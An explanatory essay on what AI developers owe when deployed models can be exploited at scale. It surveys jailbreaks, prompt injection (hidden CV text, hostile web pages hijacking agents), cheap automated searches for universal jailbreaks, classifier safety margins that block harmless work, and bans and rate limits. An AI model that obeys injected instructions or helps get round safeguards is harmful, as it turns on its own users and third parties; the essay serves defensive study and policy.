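# What AI developers owe when a deployed system can be exploited at scale

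## How a deployed AI system comes to be exploitable at scale

An AI model is a large set of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to turn an input (a question, a photograph, a folder of code) into an output. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train general-purpose models and sell access to them over the internet. One model may be drafting a school essay, checking a bank's software and retouching a wedding photograph at the same time. Customers pay for that breadth, but it also makes misuse hard to pick out. *AI governance challenges part 2*, a primer from the Centre for Future Generations, notes that whether even skills as ordinary as reading and writing are dangerous depends on what someone does with them. For example, a model that can write a good fundraising letter can also write a convincing plea for money from a scammer.

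Developers add safeguards, which are measures intended to stop a model from helping with harm. Some fail so badly that a person with no training and very little money can bypass them repeatedly and share the method widely. The developer then has to decide how to respond while courts and legislatures are still writing the rules on liability and disclosure.

### Who controls what

Suppose a travel agency puts an AI booking assistant on its website. The developer is the organisation that trained the underlying model and decided how to release it. It controls the training, the filters on its own servers and the rules for opening an account, and it can alter the model or switch it off. The agency is the deployer, a business that builds a developer's model into its own product. It writes the standing instructions that its software silently adds to every request, chooses what the assistant may do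 (search for flights, charge a card) and can add its own filters. The user writes the request and can keep rewording it for as long as the service allows.

Third parties are the people whose photographs, inboxes or computer networks the system is used on. They control almost nothing, and many of them never agreed to have anything to do with the product. But a third party can also be the attacker. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, counts the people who wrote the web pages, emails and files that the model reads while it works as actors in an AI system. Any of them can make the whole system misbehave.

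No single party has a full view of how the system is used. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can inspect incoming requests, but it may know the travel agency only as one paying account. The agency knows its customers but cannot change the model's weights, the parameters set in training. If the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download those weights, the developer cannot see the requests either, and whoever runs the model can leave out the filters.

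### Three ways to exploit a model

The best-known way to exploit a deployed model is a jailbreak, a prompting technique that gets past its safeguards. Rescorla describes two main defences. Developers train the model to refuse harmful requests, and they filter its inputs and outputs, often with a classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks requests or answers it classifies as dangerous. A narrow jailbreak unblocks one behaviour, while a universal jailbreak can be reused for most harmful requests in a domain such as biology or hacking. The research nonprofit FAR.AI, in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), sets the threshold for a universal jailbreak at more than three quarters of those requests.

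A model that almost never gives harmful help when asked directly can still be easy to exploit, so a developer that tests only with direct requests may think weak safeguards are nearly perfect. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports FAR.AI's test of a Chinese model released in October 2026. The model gave harmful help on 0.3% of direct requests, but on up to 99.4% with one short piece of reusable text.

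Sometimes a user can get harmful help just by asking, because no safeguard covers the request. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that has tested more than 30 leading systems, found that models answered some malicious requests directly, even within categories of misuse that their developers had set out to guard against. Other gaps are deliberate. When Anthropic published the scope of the cybersecurity classifiers on its Claude Fable 5 model in July 2026, it excluded fraud without malware, captcha solving and the theft of cryptocurrency wallets. Separate classifiers block some of these activities, and Anthropic does not regard others as harmful. A gap can also be very large. Grok, the image tool built into the social network X, produced sexualised pictures of real people on a mass scale. This was not a jailbreak because, by Rescorla's account,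 Grok did not effectively restrict such pictures in the first place.

In prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, so that the system works against its innocent user. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025) gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate has added hidden text telling the model to approve the application, and the model may follow it. Prompt injection can do more harm when the system is an agent, which can take actions such as sending email or making payments. Fortune (2025) described how a hidden command in a web page could lead an agent to hand over its user's emails or empty a bank account.

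*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models. They aimed to trigger a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's reply to the user, and they succeeded 8,648 times. Every model was hijacked in some attempts, with success rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. Participants had an easier task than real attackers because they could read the conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for a single attempt.

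A developer has to know which kind of exploit it is facing, because the remedy for one doesn't work for another. Banning the account stops a jailbreaker for a while, but after a prompt injection the account belongs to the victim, so banning it doesn't stop the attacker. Repairing a filter doesn't help against a request that the filter was never meant to catch.

### Why one flaw reaches so far

A flaw in a hosted model can be exploited at scale because millions of users send their requests to the same weights behind the same filters. An exploit that works for one user will usually work for the rest, and attackers can use it remotely.

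The method is also easy to copy. An expert may have spent weeks finding it, but once it is posted on a forum, the next person only has to paste it. It can also work on later models. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) found that a public jailbreak written for an older DeepSeek model worked unchanged on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Low-skill attackers got past V4-Pro's safeguards 98 to 100% of the time.

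Attacks developed against one company's model can also work on another's. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from the competition against all the models. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in the contest, worked 44 to 81% of the time on each of the others. Attacks that had beaten other models rarely worked on Opus, and none of those collected from the much weaker Qwen3 VL did. The researchers' explanation is that attacks that defeat strong safety training exploit something basic in how all these models learn to follow instructions. If so, a report of a serious flaw in the best-defended model is also a warning to competitors, whose models may be more vulnerable. The figures may be somewhat inflated because participants could adapt attacks that had worked on one model for use on another.

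Attackers can also switch between models. FAR.AI's leaderboard, which put the price of a universal jailbreak at $58 to more than $14,000 depending on the model, is based on the assumption that a person refused by one model will try another. One company's good safeguards therefore protect its reputation more than they protect the public.

One large advantage of centralisation is that the developer of a hosted model can change it once for everybody, whereas an ordinary software flaw survives on every machine whose owner has not installed the update. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) say that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers, so the claim rests on some experience. Because the developer is best placed to fix a flaw for everyone, it cannot easily say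 that fixing it was somebody else's job.

### What counts as trivial

A system is trivially exploitable when people can misuse it reliably with little money, skill or time. The money and time include everything an attacker spends before the first success. The relevant skill is in handling AI models, and an attacker needs almost none once somebody else has published the method. Reliability is how often the method works when repeated. The text that FAR.AI used on Kimi K3.1 Pro meets all these criteria.

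A safeguard's reliability depends on how many attempts an attacker can make. A safeguard that attacks get past 0.5% of the time may be good enough against a person who needs one particular answer. But someone who can make 1,000 independent attempts at that rate should expect about five successes, and the chance of at least one is over 99% (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993). Real attempts are not fully independent, since a text that fails once will often fail again, but an attacker can vary the text.

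Anthropic's draft scale for grading jailbreaks, published along with the scope of its classifiers, scores how easy a jailbreak is to use separately from what the attacker gains. Two of its four axes measure how easily an attacker can obtain the method and how much work it takes to turn it into a running attack. The other two measure the range of tasks the method unlocks and the capability gain, which is how far the misused model takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops there. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw that came to light in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw at that time would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would score nothing today because every scanner already detects it. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* (Ferreira,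 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has since proposed a rating system that also grades capability gains, scope and ease of use.

These scales suit hacking better than they suit some other harms. A skilled photo editor could always fake a nude picture of a stranger, so on a strict reading an AI tool that does it adds little capability. But most of the problem with harms of this sort is how easy they become, since the tool lets anybody make such pictures in a minute, of as many people as they like.

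### Why some flaws always remain

Ordinary software follows rules that a programmer wrote, whereas a model's behaviour comes from training. Rescorla points out that nobody can reliably predict what a model will do with a new input, even one very close to the training examples. A model can refuse a prompt one day and answer the same prompt the next. Users can write anything, in any language, so a developer cannot list and test all the dangerous inputs in advance.

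Many harmful requests look like harmless ones. For example, repairing a weakness in a program and attacking it both start with finding it. Anthropic's classifiers therefore block some requests that are probably innocent as a precaution, which the company calls a safety margin. A wider margin stops more attackers but also turns away more honest programmers, and stopping every attacker would require refusing everyone.

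Prompt injection is an even more fundamental problem. David C compares it with SQL injection, an old attack in which somebody types a database command into a web form. Programmers largely solved that problem by separating commands from data in what they send to the database. Language models make no such separation internally; they predict the next piece of text from all the text so far. OpenAI said in a blog post, quoted by Fortune, that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

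In its June 2026 *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic said it suspected that perfect resistance to jailbreaks "is not currently possible for any model provider". Anthropic had an incentive to describe jailbreaks as unavoidable, because it was fighting an order that had forced it to withdraw the model. But UK AISI had no such stake, and it had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested up to December 2025.

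In its leaderboard announcement, FAR.AI calls security "a choice, not a limit of technology", because every weakness the testers found belonged to a known class of attack with a known defence. A developer can fix each flaw it is shown, and one that leaves a well-known flaw unfixed has chosen to do so. This is compatible with the fact that no developer can currently show that its system has no remaining flaws. Every developer's safeguards will fail sooner or later, so a developer's conduct is better judged by what it did about the flaws it knew of, and those it should have expected, than by whether its safeguards failed.

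### Four courses of action

Broadly, a developer can prevent the misuse, limit its scale, withdraw the product or deny responsibility. A hypothetical case shows how much the outcome depends on which it chooses.

A developer runs an image-editing service with a million users, who upload photographs and describe the changes they want. A filter is supposed to block requests to undress real people, but someone posts a wording on a forum that gets past it. If one user in a thousand tries it, and each of those 1,000 people makes 20 pictures a day, the service produces 20,000 pictures a day of real people undressed without their consent.

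To prevent further abuse, the developer has to repair the filter. If the new version stops 19 attempts in 20, the daily number falls to 1,000, at least until someone posts a new wording that gets past it. The developer could also block all nudity, which Rescorla thinks is largely feasible. Blocking only abusive images is much harder, because a photograph doesn't show whether the person in it consented. Blocking all nudity would therefore protect more victims, but it would also block legitimate users such as life-drawing teachers and surgeons preparing lectures.

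The developer may instead accept that some attempts will get through and limit their number. It could cap each account at two edits a day of photographs that show people, which would reduce 20,000 pictures to 2,000 if nobody opens a second account. It could also search its logs for the 1,000 offenders and ban them. These are deployment corrections, restrictions that a developer places on a model after release. They reduce the harm but still leave a great many victims, and the cap also delays legitimate users, such as someone retouching a wedding album.

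Withdrawing the service, temporarily or permanently, ends access for everybody. The service stops producing abusive pictures, but 999,000 people who did nothing wrong lose a tool that some of them rely on for a living. Pictures already in circulation remain there, and some offenders will go elsewhere. Rescorla cites research finding that when the website Mr. Deepfakes closed, the activity moved to other sites and did not fall overall.

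The developer can instead blame the users, pointing to its terms of use, which forbid all this. Honest users notice no difference, but the 20,000 pictures a day continue, and each victim is left alone to identify and pursue whoever made the picture, usually someone with an anonymous account. The developer's argument has some merit because the users chose to make the pictures, but they did so using a flaw that the developer knew about and only the developer could close.

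In practice, developers combine the four responses. A company might take the service down for a week, then bring it back with a better filter and a daily cap, while arguing in court that its users were at fault.

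## Preventing misuse, and how much prevention achieves

Preventing misuse means stopping harmful help from reaching the person who asked for it. No single safeguard does this reliably, so companies use several and rely on each to catch some of what the others miss, which security engineers call defence in depth. Some developers begin by removing dangerous material from the training data. Once a hosted model is running, most of the protection comes from refusal training, classifiers, how the service handles blocked requests, and fixes for reported flaws.

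### What each layer catches and misses

In refusal training, the developer gives the model harmful requests and rewards it for declining them. This works well on people who ask plainly. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026), the technical report behind FAR.AI's comparison of models, found that leading models refused almost all of its dangerous questions about chemistry and explosives when no jailbreak was used.

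Refusal training is much less effective against disguised requests. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tested a Claude model on jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons, including types new to its safeguards. The model alone blocked 14% of the attempts, and adding classifiers raised that to more than 95%.

Anthropic builds these classifiers from what it calls a constitution, a list in ordinary language of permitted subjects, such as explaining high-school chemistry, and forbidden ones, such as acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model uses the list to generate many example requests and answers, including translations, paraphrases and known jailbreaks, and the classifiers learn from those. When a new danger appears, staff can rewrite the list and retrain the classifiers. One classifier checks the request, and another checks the answer as the model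 produces it and can cut it off.

Sharma and colleagues also invited 405 people to attack an early version, with rewards of up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The attackers had ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and in an estimated 3,000-plus hours nobody got all ten answered at even half the detail of an unguarded model. They did extract some harmful information. The researchers traced one apparent complete success to a fault in the surrounding software, which let through up to 128 tokens (roughly a hundred words) after the classifier had triggered. This early version also refused far too many harmless requests to be practical. The 95% figure comes from a later, more lenient version, which the researchers tested only with automated attacks.

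Classifiers that check the request and the answer separately will miss some harm that is apparent only when the two are read together. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found several such attacks on Anthropic's own system and replaced its two classifiers with one that checks each answer together with the request. Red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, then found 2 serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries. The older design had yielded 13 in 695,000, about twice the rate. The only universal jailbreak found for the new design took 100 hours of work, compared with an average of 27 hours for the four found for the old one.

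The finished system also uses probes, which detect signs of harmful content in the model's internal calculations and need very little compute. In over 1,700 hours of attacks on it, nobody got all eight test questions answered in the detail that an undefended model would give. But according to a footnote in the paper, experts working outside the reward programme did find universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, using automated tools and substantial effort. Good classifiers make attacks slow and difficult, which deters most people, but not impossible.

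When a service simply blocks a request, the user gets no answer, and many of the blocked users meant no harm. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a compromise for hacking requests, in which the service notifies the user of the block and sends the request to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. A programmer who triggers the classifier by accident still gets a decent answer, and an attacker doesn't get access to the capabilities that make Fable 5 dangerous. This doesn't prevent harm that the weaker model can already do, so that model needs adequate safeguards too. An attacker can also learn from the notice that a particular wording failed.

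Developers can deny attackers feedback by secretly degrading answers, as Anthropic has done in one area. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quoted a statement in which Anthropic described safeguards against using Claude to develop competing models. The safeguards make Fable 5 less effective at that work without telling the user, rather than switching to another model. Anthropic estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic. But an innocent customer who gets a bad answer cannot tell whether the model was weak or the company was holding it back. Telling users when they are switched to another model seems much fairer wherever the classifier often makes mistakes.

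The last layer, patching, works well against the exact method reported. After Amazon's researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic added a classifier that blocks their technique in over 99% of cases, though it also flags harmless coding requests more often. Patching does much less against variations. Timm and colleagues expected companies to have patched the widely circulated prompts, so they mostly wrote new prompts based on the ideas behind published jailbreaks, and many of these worked. They therefore recommend that developers turn each reported jailbreak into a general template and test every later model against it, alone and in combination with others.

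A model's safeguards may improve in one subject without improving in others. Timm and colleagues tested jailbreaks assembled by an expert and found ten that were universal for biology in Grok 4.3, but none in its successor, Grok 4.5. In chemistry, explosives, hacking, and nuclear and radiological threats, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more.

### Why Anthropic blocks harmless requests on purpose

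A classifier gives each request a score for how dangerous it looks, and the developer chooses the score at which blocking begins. For Fable 5, Anthropic sorted hacking-related requests into four classes and set the threshold with those in mind:

- Prohibited uses give attackers far more than defenders, or are plainly criminal. Ransomware and sabotage of power or water systems belong here, and the classifiers are meant to block all of it.
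- High-risk dual uses are part of a security professional's ordinary work but look just like an attack, such as breaking into a client's network to test it. Anthropic blocks these until it has better ways to confirm who is asking and with whose permission.
- Low-risk dual uses mostly help defenders. Examples are scanning systems that are open to the public and finding flaws that other tools can already find. Anthropic allows many of these requests and blocks a large fraction.
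- Benign uses include debugging, installing updates and studying for a certificate. A block here is a mistake that the company tolerates.

The blocked requests in the last two classes make up the safety margin. Anthropic would prefer to allow most of them but blocks them as a precaution. The margin also limits the harm from small jailbreaks, because an attacker who gets slightly past the classifier gets responses to requests that were probably harmless anyway. Anthropic believes that every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June 2026 was of this kind.

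A wider margin catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests, as an invented example shows. Suppose a developer receives a million requests a day about computer security, of which 1,000 come from attackers, and tries three thresholds. The lenient one catches 90% of attacks and blocks 0.1% of harmless requests. The strict one catches 99% and blocks 2%, and the very strict one catches 99.9% and blocks 15%.

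| Threshold | Attacks caught | Attacks missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 900 | 100 | 999 |
| Strict | 990 | 10 | 19,980 |
| Very strict | 999 | 1 | 149,850 |

Moving from lenient to strict stops 90 more attacks and blocks 18,981 more harmless requests, or about 211 for each attack stopped. Moving from strict to very strict stops only 9 more attacks and blocks another 14,430 harmless requests for each one. Blocking that many requests would be absurd if the typical attack were a clumsy scam email, but many people would accept it if the attack could shut down a hospital's network, especially if the blocked programmers still got an answer from a weaker model.

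The table also shows why a developer can't simply ban everyone its classifier flags. At the very strict setting, the classifier flags 150 harmless requests for every attack it catches. The catch rates would also fall in practice, because attackers who fail can reword the request and try again.

Fable 5's users lost a considerable amount. Anthropic made the margin for hacking much larger than at any earlier launch, and it went further in biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because the alternative was to delay the whole release by weeks or months. Harmless and harmful biology can be very hard to tell apart. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash, and a request for help with that work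 could look like an attempt to make a poison.

In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the biology constitution, retrained the classifier and reported about 85% fewer biology requests going to the weaker model. People asking about a blood test or a school assignment gained most. Fable 5 still wouldn't help with virology, toxicology or molecular design, so it remained unusable for professional drug development. The company said it had checked that the new classifier would generally still catch dangerous material, but the announcement contains no figure for missed attacks. Without one, outsiders can't tell how much of the 85% drop came from improving the classifier and how much from relaxing it.

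The next version relaxed the hacking safeguards too. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, users of its coding tool could expect around 60% fewer interruptions per session. Part of that drop came from a policy change that lets Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities, though it still may not write code to exploit them. Vetted professionals can apply for Mythos 5.1, which is the same model with looser safeguards. Comparing the two gives a rough measure of how much the safeguards reduce performance on legitimate work. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Some of that gap may be noise, but it is larger than most customers would guess if they were told that safeguards rarely interrupt them.

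### FAR.AI's comparison of four models

Companies usually describe their safeguards in their own terms and compare each model with its predecessor, so customers learn little about how one company's safeguards compare with another's. In July 2026, FAR.AI ran the same attacks against the flagship models of four companies: Claude Fable 5 from Anthropic, GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI, Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google and Grok 4.5 from SpaceXAI.

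Timm and colleagues collected 67 jailbreak techniques, most of them adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums. Software combined the techniques at random into 1,000 candidate jailbreaks, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500 by hand. The harmful requests covered five domains: chemical threats, biological threats, nuclear and radiological threats, explosives, and hacking. Each domain had 72 requests, half highly technical and half plainly malicious.

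Running every candidate on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers eliminated the weak ones in rounds. A candidate first had to work on at least half of 8 requests in a domain, and then on at least half of another 24. The researchers then tested the remaining candidates on all 72 requests. A candidate that succeeded on three quarters of them counted as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain. An answer counted as a success only if automated checks found that it complied, stayed on the subject and contained enough of the expected harmful detail.

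| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Among 500 expert candidates | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than about $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than about $14,000 |

One expert put together jailbreaks without tailoring them to any particular model, and 77% of them were universal in at least one domain on Grok 4.5. The expert mostly exploited the same weaknesses as the random search, but more effectively, which suggests that a company could find most of these weaknesses itself with a cheap automated test.

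The $58 and $278 figures are averages, calculated by dividing the cost of the random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost to an attacker who needs only one, screens candidates cheaply and pays for a thorough test only when one looks promising. This estimate, which discounts jailbreaks that are near-copies of each other, is $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5, depending on the domain, and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Neither range includes biology, where the random search found no universal jailbreak for either model. Under both methods, a universal jailbreak costs less to find for Grok 4.5 than for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

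The $14,000, by contrast, is an estimated minimum, and nobody found a jailbreak at that price. When 1,000 random candidates all fail, a standard statistical rule gives 95% confidence that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 such candidates would work, and the researchers converted that rate into a cost. Testing twice as many candidates without success would have doubled the figure, so it partly reflects how many FAR.AI tested. The true cost could be far higher, or unlimited if no candidate of this type works.

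The price could also be lower for an attacker using other methods. The study left out adaptive attacks, in which software repeatedly adjusts a jailbreak based on the model's responses. Timm and colleagues say that these are expensive but can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. All the prices assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. For anyone else, they indicate which model is harder to break and by roughly how much, but not what the attack would cost. The automated checks missed about 24% of the successes that human reviewers identified and wrongly counted about 2% of the failures as successes, so the totals are more likely too low than too high.

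The researchers also didn't check whether the dangerous answers were correct, which matters because a jailbreak can make a model less competent. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of difficult science questions, and its score fell from 74.2% to 49% under one jailbreak and to 32.3% under another. Timm and colleagues respond that newer research finds this drop disappears as models become more capable. If that's right, it would be unwise to count on jailbroken models giving wrong answers.

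Other organisations have since published their own results. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI security testing company Gray Swan, reports the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. In November 2026, the reported chance for chemical weapons was 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, at least one in 50 would succeed about 95% of the time against the Google model and about half the time against the OpenAI model. A single success achieves much less than a universal jailbreak, so we can't tell from these numbers whether Google has caught up since July.

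Another flaw in FAR.AI's ranking is that it counts only harmful answers, so a model that refused every request would come top. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index in December that scores models on both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, and tests whether refusals hold under common jailbreak techniques. This index is a better guide for customers, though a single score can hide which of the two a model is bad at. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, says there is still no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them between models.

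### Is a gap in safeguards a choice?

FAR.AI published its own proposal, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards, with the leaderboard. Version 1.0 covers hacking and weapons capable of mass casualties. It requires that no known or easily discovered jailbreak of the listed types can reliably get a model to give usable help with either. To meet the standard, Timm and colleagues recommend independent filters that check requests and answers in the context of the whole conversation, along with monitoring of the model's hidden reasoning and internal signals. They also recommend training the model to put the developer's instructions above the user's.

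Passing doesn't show that a model is secure, because the standard omits many attacks. Failing is more informative, because more than one leading company already uses publicly described defences against the attacks on the list. FAR.AI bases its claim that security is a choice on this fact. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments could make the standard a condition of buying AI systems. Companies that fall short could reply that the defences cost too much, block legitimate work or soon go out of date.

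In early 2025, it was reasonable to object that classifiers used too much computing. Those that Sharma and colleagues built added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model, which is a lot for a company serving millions of people. Checking questions and answers together increased that overhead by about another 50%. Cunningham and colleagues then cut the increased overhead by a factor of more than 40, mainly by screening all traffic with a detector that uses very little computing and sending only suspicious exchanges to one that uses more. If the 2025 percentage still roughly applies, the new system adds about 1%.

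Besides computing, developers have to pay people to write the constitutions, train the classifiers and attack them. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number working on its safeguards. Timm and colleagues say that the strongest defences they tested seem to be the result of more than a year's work. A small developer might fairly say that it can't afford this, but the same claim would not be very convincing from Google or SpaceXAI. Their models also resisted the random search in biology, so they evidently could build decent safeguards for a subject when they made it a priority.

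Safeguards also interfere less with legitimate work than they did, at least when they are narrow. The 2025 classifiers refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic, while the 2026 system flagged 0.05%, or 500 requests in a million instead of 3,800. But those classifiers covered only help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Safeguards as broad as those on Fable 5 at launch interfere far more with legitimate work. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in mid-July, when it was still blocking almost all biology, so a perfect score in biology is not much of an achievement.

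This would be a serious problem for FAR.AI's argument if only Fable 5 had passed, but the researchers also found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 or for Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier model with a smaller safety margin. It therefore seems possible to meet the standard while blocking much less than Fable 5 did. The test requests also have few innocent uses, because experts reviewed the technical ones to remove those with a plausible legitimate purpose. The experts agreed less about chemistry and explosives, where dangerous procedures overlap with industrial ones, so a company might have a better excuse for some leniency there.

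The remaining objection is that defences age, and they do. Anthropic's 2025 classifiers needed replacing within a year because people had found new ways around them, and FAR.AI plans to revise the standard for the same reason. A model that passes one month could fail the next, and it would be unfair to call that the company's choice. But the July failures weren't caused by new discoveries. FAR.AI says that some of the successful jailbreaks used building blocks that a person could find online in about fifteen minutes. Ageing is a reason to keep spending on safeguards, and it can excuse a company for missing a recent attack, but not for missing old and public ones.

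So FAR.AI's claim mostly holds for rich companies that host their own models, provided it is limited to well-known attacks on the most dangerous subjects. It is weaker for small developers, and for broad safeguards that heavily burden honest users. Leaving a weakness in place is also only a choice if the developer knows about it. SpaceXAI might say that it hadn't realised how easily Grok 4.5 would break, although running a similar test itself would have been cheap. It could no longer say this after July 2026, when FAR.AI gave the affected companies the full transcripts of successful jailbreaks.

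## Limiting the scale of harm when misuse cannot be prevented

Even the models that resisted FAR.AI's attacks will let some misuse through, so a developer also needs ways to limit how much harm each attacker can do. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, set out the main options. They were writing for a think tank, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, and they borrowed from the way security teams respond to break-ins. Their concern was catastrophe, such as a model helping someone design a pathogen, but most of their tools also work against fraud or fake nudes. They sorted the tools into five groups:

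- Restrictions on users block known abusers or, more drastically, admit only people on an approved list.
- Limits on frequency cap how many requests the model will take in an hour or a day, or how many users and applications it serves.
- Restrictions on features include filtering answers, shortening the text that the model can consider at once and stopping customers from retraining it.
- Restrictions on uses forbid high-stakes applications, or cut the model off from the web and other software.
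- Shutdown ranges from taking the model off the market to destroying it.

Shutdown is the last resort because it can break every product that customers have built on the model. O'Brien and colleagues wanted companies to have milder tools ready so that they would act early, on a suspicion. A company that can only switch everything off will probably wait too long. None of these tools works on an open-weight model.

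### Planning the response in advance

O'Brien and colleagues divide a response into preparation, monitoring, execution and follow-up. In one of their hypothetical cases, a company raises the number of prompts that customers can send each hour. Agents built on the model used to stall several minutes into every hour, but now they can run continuously, and start-ups sell them to the public. Journalists then discover that political operatives are using such agents to destabilise a small country's government. Other agents are stealing secrets about computer chips.

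The company already has a plan for cases where users extend the model's abilities in dangerous ways, and a list of customers, such as emergency services, that must keep full access. Its monitoring team sees the press reports and alerts the head of security. Following the plan, the company restores the hourly limit for everyone not on the list, emails its customers, and informs government agencies and other developers. Afterwards, it identifies the attackers and adds more tracking. It lifts the limit again after several months.

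The limit works because these agents need many prompts, while a person typing questions might never notice it. But the company learns of the misuse from journalists, after much of the damage is done. Better monitoring would have helped more than a faster response.

Companies now practise much of the last three stages. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes a cycle in which staff detect and investigate suspicious activity, identify who is responsible where they can, ban the accounts and use the findings to improve safeguards. Preparation has been less consistent. After the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic said it was setting up a team to monitor the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, and would start deploying countermeasures as soon as it confirmed a jailbreak of the most severe class. But when the US government ordered it to cut off foreign nationals in June 2026,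 it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everybody, including American customers it could otherwise have kept serving.

### Bans and replacement accounts

Companies publicise bans more than any other response. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, only some of its bans in that period. OpenAI (2025) said it had disrupted more than 40 networks of abusers since February 2024. Google also disables abusive accounts. These figures show that the companies are looking for misuse but exclude abusers nobody caught, so we can't use them to work out how much harm the bans prevented.

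Banning accounts can reduce harm even if the safeguards do not improve. Suppose 1,000 people each use one account to make 200 harmful requests, and half the requests succeed, producing 100,000 harmful outputs. If the developer bans each account after 20 attempts, the total falls to 10,000. But if every banned user returns with four more accounts, and each of those is also banned after 20 attempts, the total rises to 50,000.

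The total is the number of people, multiplied by the accounts each person uses, the attempts made on each account and the success rate. A developer can try to reduce any of these:

| Situation | Calculation | Harmful outputs |
|---|---|---|
| No bans | 1,000 × 1 × 200 × 50% | 100,000 |
| Ban after 20 attempts | 1,000 × 1 × 20 × 50% | 10,000 |
| Each banned user opens four more accounts | 1,000 × 5 × 20 × 50% | 50,000 |
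| Identity checks allow only one more account | 1,000 × 2 × 20 × 50% | 20,000 |
| Four more accounts, but better classifiers | 1,000 × 5 × 20 × 5% | 5,000 |

If the users each opened nine replacement accounts, they would be back to 200 attempts, and the bans would only have delayed and inconvenienced them.

Replacing accounts at this rate is realistic for an organised group. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accuses the Chinese company Alibaba of using fraudulent accounts for distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. After Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping distillation by a competitor, and outsiders can't check its logs. But Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) also describes attackers who automate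 registration, exploit free trials and pool many accounts so that losing one hardly matters.

Anthropic tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them and act against those accounts together. Google's researchers similarly recommend looking for the network infrastructure that pooled accounts share. This should work better than waiting for each new account to misbehave, though it could catch innocent people who use the same infrastructure.

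### What rate limits can and can't do

A rate limit gives a developer time to investigate. If staff need two days to confirm that an account is abusive, a cap of ten requests a day limits its owner to 20 requests before the ban, compared with 200 if the account can make 100 a day.

Most customer usage caps probably have more to do with scarce computing power than with safety. For example, when Fable 5 returned in July 2026, Anthropic let many subscribers spend up to half their weekly allowance on it for the first week, then charged for further use. Such a cap also restricts abusers, but it may be far too generous to stop them. A price can also limit use, although Nolan (2026), in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*, reported that critics called X's decision to restrict image generation to paying users "not effective".

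Strict caps on requests per account are most useful against abuse that needs high volume from each account. At its peak, the campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. With a cap of 100 a day, it would have needed about 30,000 accounts to send as many. The cap would also obstruct programmers whose coding agents make hundreds of requests in an afternoon.

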